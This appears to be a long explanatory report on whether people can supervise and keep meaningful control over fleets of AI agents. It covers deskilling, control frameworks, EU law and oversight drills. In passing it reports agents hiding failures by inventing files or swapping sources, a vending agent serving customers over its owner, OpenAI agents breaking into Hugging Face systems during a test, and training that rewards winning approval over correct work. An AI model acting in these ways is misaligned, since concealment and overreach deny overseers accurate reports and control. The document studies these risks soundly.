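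The best-known measurement of this loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Patients whose doctors find adenomas more often are less likely to develop cancer later. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. The software ran only on some days, so the study could compare examinations done without it in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

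The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients on days when they worked without it. The difference was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

Something other than the software may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, so they cannot rule out that the doctors were rushing more. Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. The later patients may have had fewer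 adenomas to find, although the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

If the software was the cause, the doctors probably hadn't forgotten how to spot an adenoma. They had 27.6 years of experience on average, and three months is a short time to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become less motivated and focused when they worked without the software. That would be a problem of attention, which practice alone might not fix.

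A Norwegian trial found no lasting effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period when they used similar software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the software, because the Norwegians had stopped while the Polish doctors were still using theirs on other days.

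The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive. Its margin of error allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23% among the experienced doctors. These doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

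### Skills that people never learn

The evidence is stronger for people who are learning something new. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial that Anthropic ran with 52 software engineers. All had used Python weekly for at least a year, but none knew Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to write two programs with it. According to AI Productivity, half could ask the language model GPT-4o for help, and the others had only web search and written documentation.

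Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%, as Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports. The difference is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the higher score, though Anthropic describes it as 17% lower. The AI group had finished the task slightly faster, but that difference could easily be chance.

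The gap was widest on questions about debugging. PPC Land reports that the engineers without AI ran into three times as many errors while they worked, including errors specific to Trio that the quiz covered. Solving these themselves probably taught them how the library fails. A supervisor needs the same knowledge to judge an agent's code.

How people used the AI also seemed to matter. Those who asked it to explain concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%, according to InfoQ. A few others had it write the code and then checked that they understood it. They averaged 86% and took 24 minutes, about as long as the people without AI.

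These differences between styles are only suggestive, because people chose their own style and the AI group had 26 members. Engineers who already understood more may have asked better questions. The quiz came minutes after the task, so it doesn't show what people would remember a month later. The participants had a chat assistant and still had to put the program together themselves. They might have learned even less with an agent that could do the whole task.

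*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants solved puzzles alone, then with AI help on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the final round. They may have asked because they were already struggling, so the help may not have been the cause.

### Knowing how a result came about

Even a skilled supervisor knows less about a particular piece of work than the person who did it. Someone who repairs a program by hand reads code that turns out to be irrelevant and tries fixes that fail. As one engineer told Anthropic (2025) in a survey of its own staff, "this entire time you're building a model of how the system works". If an agent goes straight to the fault, the engineer gets the repair without learning how the system works. If an agent later suggests a fix that somebody has already tried and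 abandoned, the engineer may not know why it is a bad idea.

Passi and Singh describe a related problem. They distinguish a method, which is an agreed way of doing a task that other people can repeat, defend or dispute, from an agent's working, which is whatever steps it happened to take on one run. The agent that used one fruit fly to represent a whole group got an acceptable number, but no biologist would have defended those steps.

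A reviewer who knows that the work followed a standard method can check a few critical steps without learning its whole history. The history matters much more when the agent has improvised. A supervisor could therefore insist on a particular method, but this would rule out good alternatives. Ryo, the lead researcher in the fruit-fly laboratory, was willing to accept either a simple speed cutoff or a trained classifier for deciding when a fly's leg was on the ground. But he needed to know that the agent had applied the method to the right signal and at the right moments.

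Managers and professors also lose this kind of knowledge when they delegate to people, but they can usually ask the employee or student months later what went wrong. Once an agent's session ends, the knowledge remains only in its records, which may not explain why the agent made a choice. Agents can keep a log of failed attempts, as Nguyen's did during his cosmology project. Passi and Singh's evidence comes mainly from one laboratory, and it does not measure how many more faults people catch when they have done some of the work themselves.

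### Small decisions that settle the result

An agent makes many choices that seem too minor to mention. Passi and Singh give the example of a paper that says researchers "removed outliers" (unusually extreme values). The phrase can hide decisions about which measurements were errors and how much variation the result could tolerate.

Suppose an insurance company tests a new claims form, and a manager asks an agent whether it saves time. These invented figures are the minutes that staff took to process ten claims with each form:

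- Old form: 42, 45, 47, 48, 50, 50, 52, 53, 55, 58
- New form: 38, 40, 42, 43, 45, 45, 48, 51, 71, 97

The old form took 50 minutes on average. The result for the new form depends on what the agent does with the last two claims. It could use any of three common rules, two based on the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the values are) and one on the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values):

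| Values the agent removes | Claims removed | New form's average | Compared with the old form |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 standard deviations from the mean | None | 52 minutes | 2 minutes slower |
| More than 2 standard deviations from the mean | 97 | 47 minutes | 3 minutes faster |
| More than 1.5 interquartile ranges outside the middle half | 71 and 97 | 44 minutes | 6 minutes faster |

None of the rules removes a claim from the old form's list. The agent could accurately report that "after removing outliers, the new form saves six minutes per claim". The manager would then adopt the new form without knowing that a different textbook rule would have made it look slower.

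The right choice depends on why those two claims took so long. If a clerk went to lunch with the clock running, the 97 is a mistake and should be removed. If the new form is hard to use for complicated claims, the slow cases may be the most important finding. Someone who had timed the claims would probably know the reason, but neither the agent nor the manager can tell from the numbers.

A real analysis involves many such choices. Five choices with three reasonable options each would produce 243 versions of the result. Human analysts face the same choices and sometimes pick whatever gives the answer they want. A fleet adds the risk that copies of the same model, which tend to choose the same option, will push hundreds of reports in the same direction.

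Agents also make this problem easier to handle. An agent can quickly run all 243 versions and report how many favour the new form, which few human analysts would have time to do. Or the manager can choose the rule before seeing the data. Both remedies require someone to know that the choice matters, and people usually learn that by analysing data themselves.

### Where future supervisors will come from

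Many of today's supervisors learned their trade before agents existed. One senior engineer in Anthropic's 2025 survey said he mainly used AI when he already knew what the answer should look like, an ability he developed by doing software engineering "the hard way". It also took experience to see the danger in a proposal from Claude that a security engineer described as "really smart in the dangerous way" and like the work of a talented junior engineer.

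People need coding skills to supervise Claude, but using Claude may erode those skills, a problem Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision." Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Their answers are good evidence of what worries them, but not of whether their skills have declined. The answers were not anonymous, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond.

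Beginners also learn from colleagues, and some of that contact is disappearing. One employee said 80% to 90% of their questions now went to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came to him less often, though he thought they got better answers and learned faster. He may be right about the answers, but hearing beginners' questions also teaches senior staff what beginners misunderstand.

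If employers train fewer beginners, the shortage of supervisors will take years to appear. Suppose a profession has 100 people experienced enough to supervise. Four retire each year, and four beginners start the eight years of training needed to replace them. If employers halve their intake today, there will still be 100 supervisors in eight years, because people already in training will keep qualifying. After that, the number will fall by two a year, and hiring more beginners will take another eight years to help. Anthropic's falling share of junior hires could therefore cause a problem long before anyone at the company notices a lack of reviewers.

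Hiring beginners is not enough if agents do the work that would have trained them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, those whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. The study found no such link among users who had qualified for major international contests. One explanation is that the contests, which ban AI, select people who use it to support their practice instead of replacing it. But the study is observational, and the contestants may be people who would learn quickly under any conditions.

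AI does not always hold beginners back. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it, although the study included only six doctors. In the Norwegian trial, the seven less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of patients before they had the software, 39.5% while they used it and 36.3% afterwards. The last figure was no real improvement on the first once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

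This evidence may not apply to agents. The colonoscopy software marks growths on a screen but leaves the trainee to perform the examination, whereas an agent can complete the whole task. An agent that only pointed out possible faults in a beginner's code would be more like the colonoscopy software.

### When poor supervision trains the next system

Weaker supervision could also make later agents harder to supervise. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which careless approvals lead training to favour agents whose work is easy to approve. This can happen without developers intending it, whenever they measure approval but want correct work that someone has checked.

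The evidence for each step varies:

| Step in the loop | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Long use of AI weakens people's skill or attention | Mixed for experienced people's skill, better for attention |
| Inattentive people approve bad work | Good, including Anthropic's test with a dangerous command |
| Developers use approval to train or evaluate systems | Common practice, but the weight of careless approvals is unknown |
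| Training makes agents better at winning approval than at the work | Indirect, from chatbots that flatter their users |
| The resulting agents weaken supervision further | Conjecture |

As evidence for the training step, Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted chatbots that agreed with them too readily. Another study found that users gave favourable ratings to conversations with Claude that had left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality. Both results show that approval can reward the wrong behaviour, but not that approvals from tired supervisors have changed how an agent reports its work.

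Mitchell and colleagues also worry that agents could learn which failures people are unlikely to notice. They cite experiments in which agents hid failures by inventing files or substituting other sources for ones they could not reach. These experiments show that agents sometimes conceal problems, but not that they learned to do so because reviewers were careless.

The researchers label their diagram of the loop "potential". The loop's strength also depends on how developers train agents. If they rely mostly on automated tests or feedback from other AI systems, careless human approvals will have less influence, though those systems have their own blind spots. Developers who do use approvals could compare a sample with independent checks and discard any given to faulty work.

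### The case for letting skills go

People have given up many skills to machines without much regret. Few programmers now write the low-level instructions that a processor runs, because a compiler translates their code for them. Several of Anthropic's engineers see agents as the next step. One was glad to have learned to build a basic data structure by hand but felt no need to keep doing it. Another admitted that his skills were getting worse, but thought they "could come back if they ever needed to".

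This argument works well when the machine is reliable enough that nobody has to check it. A compiler applies fixed rules and a calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, so their users can forget how to do the work themselves. In the Bun port, for example, the Rust compiler now rejects many memory errors that programmers used to have to spot. Agents are not yet that dependable on most complex work, so their supervisors still need the skills that the agents replace.

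People could also use the time that delegation saves to exercise better judgement. Some of Anthropic's engineers said they now thought more about the product and its users. But employees estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have happened, so they probably spent some of the saved time producing more work that needed judging. The survey could not show how they spent the rest.

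The idea that skills will return when needed is plausible for experts, who have years of practice. The Norwegian trial fits this idea but does not prove it, because it never measured a decline from which the doctors could recover. The idea is much less plausible for beginners, because they have not yet learned the skills.

### How to tell which losses matter

Companies collect a lot of data from AI products on how people use the skills they already have (the stock), but little on whether people are gaining new ones (formation). *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this the "stock–formation gap". Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning across the workforce.

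A better test would measure supervision directly. Researchers could randomly assign some supervisors to work without AI for a few hours a week, then after a year give all the supervisors the same agent output with planted faults. If both groups caught about the same number of faults, the lost practice would not matter much for supervision, even if those who always used AI had become slower at the work itself. Repeating the test with beginners over several years would show whether they were learning to supervise.

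Researchers could test how much knowledge of the particular case matters by having half the reviewers attempt part of a task before checking an agent's version. To test how much the small decisions matter, an organisation could rerun a sample of finished analyses with other reasonable choices and count how often the conclusion changed. A supervisor could safely leave most of these choices to agents if the conclusion changed in one analysis out of 100, but would need to make more of them or see the alternatives if it changed in 30.

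Researchers should also measure how long a lost skill takes to return. A developer can usually spend a week relearning how part of a program works, but a doctor whose software fails during an examination has no time to relearn the skill.

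## Whether people keep meaningful control over outcomes

A supervisor who misses errors, works from summaries and gets little practice may still choose what the agents work on and be able to stop them. Whether that amounts to control depends on what control requires. Lawyers and philosophers took up this problem in the debate over autonomous weapons, because an officer could be formally in charge of a weapon without being able to influence what it attacked. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* points out that people can remain technically in the loop, or legally liable, when they can no longer direct the system. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that involving a person guarantees little when a system works far faster than people can.

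### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions for such control, adapted from philosophical work on free will. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons. The tracing condition requires that its behaviour can be traced back to at least one designer or user who understands what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for it.

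Whether an agent tracks people's reasons depends on what it would do if those reasons were different. Suppose a supervisor wants her afternoons free and her agent books only morning meetings. If it would have booked mornings anyway, because the calendar tool lists those slots first, it was not tracking her reason. She could test this by asking for free mornings instead and seeing whether the bookings move to the afternoon.

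*Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians' attitudes to decision-support software, points out that someone also has to decide whose reasons and which values the system should follow. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude to make a profit from a small office vending machine. Claude lost money. Employees talked it into steep discounts, and it repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices but lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a PlayStation 5. The agent responded readily to the customers' reasons rather than the owner's.

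Tracing can fail even when an agent does excellent work. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) quotes Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven as saying that systems without a person who understands and endorses their actions are not under meaningful human control, "no matter how intelligent and reason-responsive they may be".

The conditions for control were meant for systems that many people build and operate, and according to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), it is enough if some of those people meet them. This helps a supervisor of 64 agents, who can rely on one colleague to understand the database and another to understand the model. But everyone can then easily assume that somebody else understands the whole system.

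### Actions, results and goals

People can control a fleet of agents at one level but not at another, so the table applies both conditions separately to single actions, finished results and the choice of goals.

| Level | Tracking holds if | Tracing holds if |
|---|---|---|
| Single actions | The agents would act differently under different instructions or limits | Someone knows what the agents may do and answers for those permissions |
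| Finished results | The results would change if the supervisor's standards changed | Someone can explain how a result came about and answers for it |
| Choice of goals | The fleet's work would change if people's priorities changed | Someone understands what the goal involves and chose it themselves |

People can control each action a system takes without controlling the overall outcome, partly because some of their reasons apply to a single action and others to a whole series. In 2020 Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrated this with a self-driving car. The car can brake, merge and give way correctly and still fail to follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

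Baum and colleagues apply the idea to an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. There is a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full slot or a minor topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, so they lose out to journalists and collaborators who booked earlier. Suppose the agent receives 20 requests from students in a week and 80 from other people, and declines 15 student requests and 10 others. It has declined 75% of the students' requests and 12.5% of everyone else's. The leader considers supervising students one of her main duties, but she could still read all 25 refusals and approve each one. A count by type of sender would quickly show her the problem.

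The fruit-fly shortcut reached an acceptable result through unacceptable steps. Schwartz chose what to work on but tends to agree with Claude outside his own field, so he has much more control over the goals than over the results.

Control over goals can also fail when the lower levels of control work. Suppose a manager picks three of ten research proposals each month, agents carry them out exactly as she asks, and she can explain every result. If one model wrote all ten proposals and tends to propose questions it can test quickly, she will rarely see an important question that takes a long time to test. She makes every decision, but she might have chosen differently from a wider list. Writing down her own ideas before she opens the model's list would help her notice what it leaves out.

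### Setting goals, limits and tests

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that people can control AI without approving each step. When machines took over much of the manual work in factories, people moved to monitoring assembly lines, checking quality and dealing with breakdowns. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of jobs to consist of controlling AI in similar ways. Engineers in other fields already use many of the tools for this, including audits, circuit breakers that shut off a misbehaving system, and the rule that a program gets only the access it needs. Companies have a commercial reason to use these tools, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be profitable.

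The Bun port supports this view. Sumner did not approve each change, but when he altered a workflow, the agents' behaviour changed with it, as tracking requires.

OpenAI's account of its own research is also consistent with this. In September 2026 the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It emphasised that people still set its research priorities, and reported that more than half of its successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks had needed human intervention.

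People at OpenAI were choosing the goals and, in most of these tasks, also correcting the work. As agents improve, people will probably intervene less, and the company will depend more on its choice of priorities. The figures cannot show how well choosing priorities would work without corrections, because people were doing both at the time. They also cover only successful tasks, so they leave out any that failed because nobody intervened.

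OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, even though OpenAI had chosen the test's goal. Choosing the goal gives people control only if the agents' actions continue to depend on it.

### Deciding in advance

Baum and colleagues agree that nobody can approve every action, but they want supervisors to specify much more than a goal. They propose anticipatory oversight, in which the supervisor writes down beforehand which reasons the agent should respect. They call the document a normative agenda and give it four kinds of content:

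- Purposes: what the agent should pursue, and what takes priority when purposes conflict.
- Authorisation boundaries: what it may do, and with which tools, data and people.
- Considerations: the values and duties that apply when the rules do not settle a case, such as a professor's duty to her students.
- Escalation triggers: when it must hand a decision back, for instance because it is uncertain or its decisions are drifting in one direction.

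Nobody can write a complete agenda on the first try, so the supervisor inspects the results after each run, finds what she left out and revises the agenda. The group leader might learn from a week of refusals that she cares more about students than her instructions suggested. Her revision has to reach the agent quickly, or the next results she inspects will still come from the old version.

The agenda also helps settle who must answer for a failure. The leader must answer for it if she left her duty to students out of the agenda or never looked at the pattern of refusals. If she wrote a clear agenda and the system could not apply it, the company that provided the system must answer. If everyone did their job and something still went wrong, the leader owes the people affected an explanation because she had the opportunity to take precautions, but she does not necessarily deserve blame. Baum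 and colleagues call this strict moral answerability.

They acknowledge that an organisation could turn all of this into "oversight theatre", with well-kept agendas and inspection records that change nothing. Their account of responsibility also covers only one supervisor and excludes agents that negotiate with each other, so it would need more work before it fitted a company where several people supervise the same agents. It is also an untested philosophical proposal. They think current agents probably don't meet its technical requirements, and argue that if high-risk uses need this kind of oversight, companies should postpone those uses until agents do.

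Blycha and colleagues want software to enforce decisions that people make in advance. Under their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a registry would link every agent to a legally responsible person. That person would approve a legal document written in both ordinary language and code. Before the agent carried out an action, a separate component would compare the action with the document and return one of four verdicts:

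- allow the action
- deny it
- forward it to a central system that has information the component lacks
- escalate it to the responsible person

Blycha and colleagues compare this with setting the prices at which to buy and sell shares. The trades happen without the investor, but it is still fair to treat them as the investor's own. AULA would also suit fleets of agents, because an agent could not give its subagents more authority than it has, and a single revocation would apply to all of them.

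The wording of the written rules determines how many decisions reach a person. If a fleet of agents takes 10,000 actions a day and escalates 1% of them, the supervisor has 100 decisions to make, which take five hours at three minutes each. If it escalates 0.1%, the supervisor has ten, and the rules have to cover the other 90 correctly.

Rules will miss some things. An agent could obey a spending limit and a list of approved customers and still mislead one of those customers about a price. AULA could have another AI system judge whether a message is misleading, but that system can make mistakes too. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their design reduces unlawful acts without eliminating them, and that it cannot make a person think carefully about an escalated decision. They plan to measure the benefit in simulations, so there is no evidence yet of its size.

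### Blame without control

AULA records who gave each approval, so an employer could identify anyone who approved a harmful action without thinking. That might make people more careful, but it could also be unfair. In Anthropic's test with a dangerous command, such a record would have listed 910 of the 1,053 testers (86%), and a task that so many people fail is probably badly designed.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a moral crumple zone, because they absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of the cases in her 2019 paper is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Public discussion focused much more on their mistakes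 than on the automation that had left them with little practice at flying by hand.

Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded in 2022 that people often cannot do what such policies expect of them. Requiring oversight can then make a flawed algorithm look acceptable without making it safer. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that their form of oversight works.

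Passi and Singh argue that the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them should share responsibility for oversight. Builders determine what users can see and control, while deployers determine how much time and what authority users have. Passi and Singh want deployers to specify who can halt an agent, revoke its access, order a rerun or contest a result, and to treat this as part of someone's job instead of an extra duty. They also recommend that deployers insist on access to the relevant records before adopting an agent, because a vendor may be less willing to provide them after an incident.

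When responsibility is shared, each party may blame the others. Baum and colleagues reply that the supervisor and the provider can both be fully answerable for the same harm, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity. Their argument is ethically sound but harder to apply at work, where managers may treat an employee's explanation as an admission of guilt. Naming a responsible person is still useful, since somebody has to be able to explain what happened. But before an employer blames that person, it should have to show that they had the time, information and authority to prevent the harm.

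### Losing control through reasonable steps

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a slower danger, which they call gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies and governments have served people partly because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills most of these roles, people could lose the influence that this need gives them, even if no AI system tries to seize power. For instance, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens.

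The same thing could happen on a smaller scale inside a company. Suppose a firm lets agents approve routine purchases because they do it as well as the staff and more cheaply. Its competitors have to follow or charge higher prices. A year later the agents choose the suppliers, and after that they draft the budget. Nobody decides to give agents control of the firm, but a manager would struggle to justify refusing any single step. Passi and Singh mention a recent proposal by Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha to have AI coordinate work across an organisation and reduce the need for managers. The proposal would also remove some of the people best placed to notice a problem.

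One could infer from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a firm that delegated too much to AI agents would make expensive mistakes and take the work back. This is plausible when the mistakes cost the firm money, but less so when customers or the public bear the losses, or when the firm no longer employs anyone who can do the work.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument is theoretical, and figures on AI use cannot show whether it is correct. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude "led" grew quickly in 2026, but a company can delegate quickly without losing control. Tracking suggests a better measure, which is how long a company takes to stop or redirect its agents after its leaders change their minds. If that time grows every year, the company is losing control even if all the results are good.

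### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The provider, meaning the company that develops a system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
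- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state

In 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as education and justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. Most agents are AI systems under the Act, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that they are not necessarily high-risk. Article 14 would apply to a fleet that screens job applications, but normally not to one that ports software, like Sumner's.

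The Act does not limit how many agents one person may oversee. It requires oversight measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Suppose a recruiter supervises 15 agents that screen applications, and has time to read 36 of the 240 decisions they make each day. A button that pauses all 15 should meet the duty to provide a way to stop them. The recruiter can reverse a rejection only after opening it, and 204 decisions a day stay unopened. Reading alone would be a poor way to monitor for anomalies, though a display of rejection rates by age or type of school might reveal unfair patterns.

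One person could therefore plausibly satisfy Article 14 with many agents if the agents do similar work, the doubtful cases reach that person, and there is time to correct each rejection before it goes out. Without those conditions, the system could have every feature on the list and still not allow anyone to oversee it "effectively". Baum and colleagues think anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14, but expect this to depend on the case.

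Gardhouse and colleagues are more sceptical. They argue that Article 14 assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and can halt or reverse it. An automatic shutdown works only if someone foresaw what should trigger it. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, and may be impossible after an irreversible action. Providers also depend on the underlying model's developer for information about how the model behaves, and the Act does not require the developer to disclose enough.

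The two papers also disagree about what employers must do as deployers. Both say that the deployer must assign oversight to competent people. Gardhouse and colleagues think the deployer has little obligation beyond that, and need not put the provider's oversight measures into practice. If they are right, an employer could give a provider's excellent oversight tools to someone with no time to use them. Baum and colleagues suggest that the deployer's duties could extend to writing the agenda. A provider could reduce the uncertainty by stating in its instructions how many agents one person may oversee, since deployers must follow those instructions.

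### Conditions that can be checked

An organisation can check several conditions that meaningful control depends on, though it cannot measure control directly. One condition is that people can reverse what the agents do. To check this, the organisation can list the actions its agents can take and try to undo a sample of each kind, for example by restoring a deleted file or recovering a payment. If an action cannot be undone, a person should approve it before an agent takes it. In Anthropic's February data, about 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, a group of agents taking 10,000 actions a day would need about 80 approvals a day, which one person could manage with some care.

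People also need enough time to notice a problem, understand it and stop the agent before the damage becomes permanent. A supervisor who reviews 15 agents in turn, spending ten minutes on each, gets back to each one every 150 minutes. If the agents' emails go out immediately, the supervisor will find a bad one too late. Delaying outgoing emails by three hours would leave half an hour to stop it, and a drill with a harmless fault would show whether that is enough.

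The person who notices a problem needs the authority to stop the work without first persuading a manager. A drill can test this too, but it should include a false alarm, because people who get into trouble for stopping sound work will hesitate the next time. The organisation should also record who decides to continue after an alert. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test on 27 June but advised that it could go on. Even full authority inside a company has limits, because, as Reid and colleagues emphasise, some controls are out of the company's reach once its agents deal with those of other organisations.

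Organisations should know what share of serious defects their reviewers catch, which they can estimate by planting known defects. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. Catching 42 of 60 would narrow the range to between 57% and 81%. A company that plants one defect each working day would need about three months to reach 60 and get a useful estimate, and would have to start again after a major change to the agents or the work.

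Finally, a named person should be able to explain any result. To check this, someone else can pick a finished result at random and ask that person how the agents reached it, which choices could have changed it, and why the method met the field's standards. The person may consult records and colleagues, but should not just repeat the agent's summary. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* recommends working from the raw session record, because an account written from memory can make the process seem more coherent than it was. The biologists in the fruit-fly laboratory could have given such an explanation only after reading the agent's steps, and by then they no longer accepted the result.
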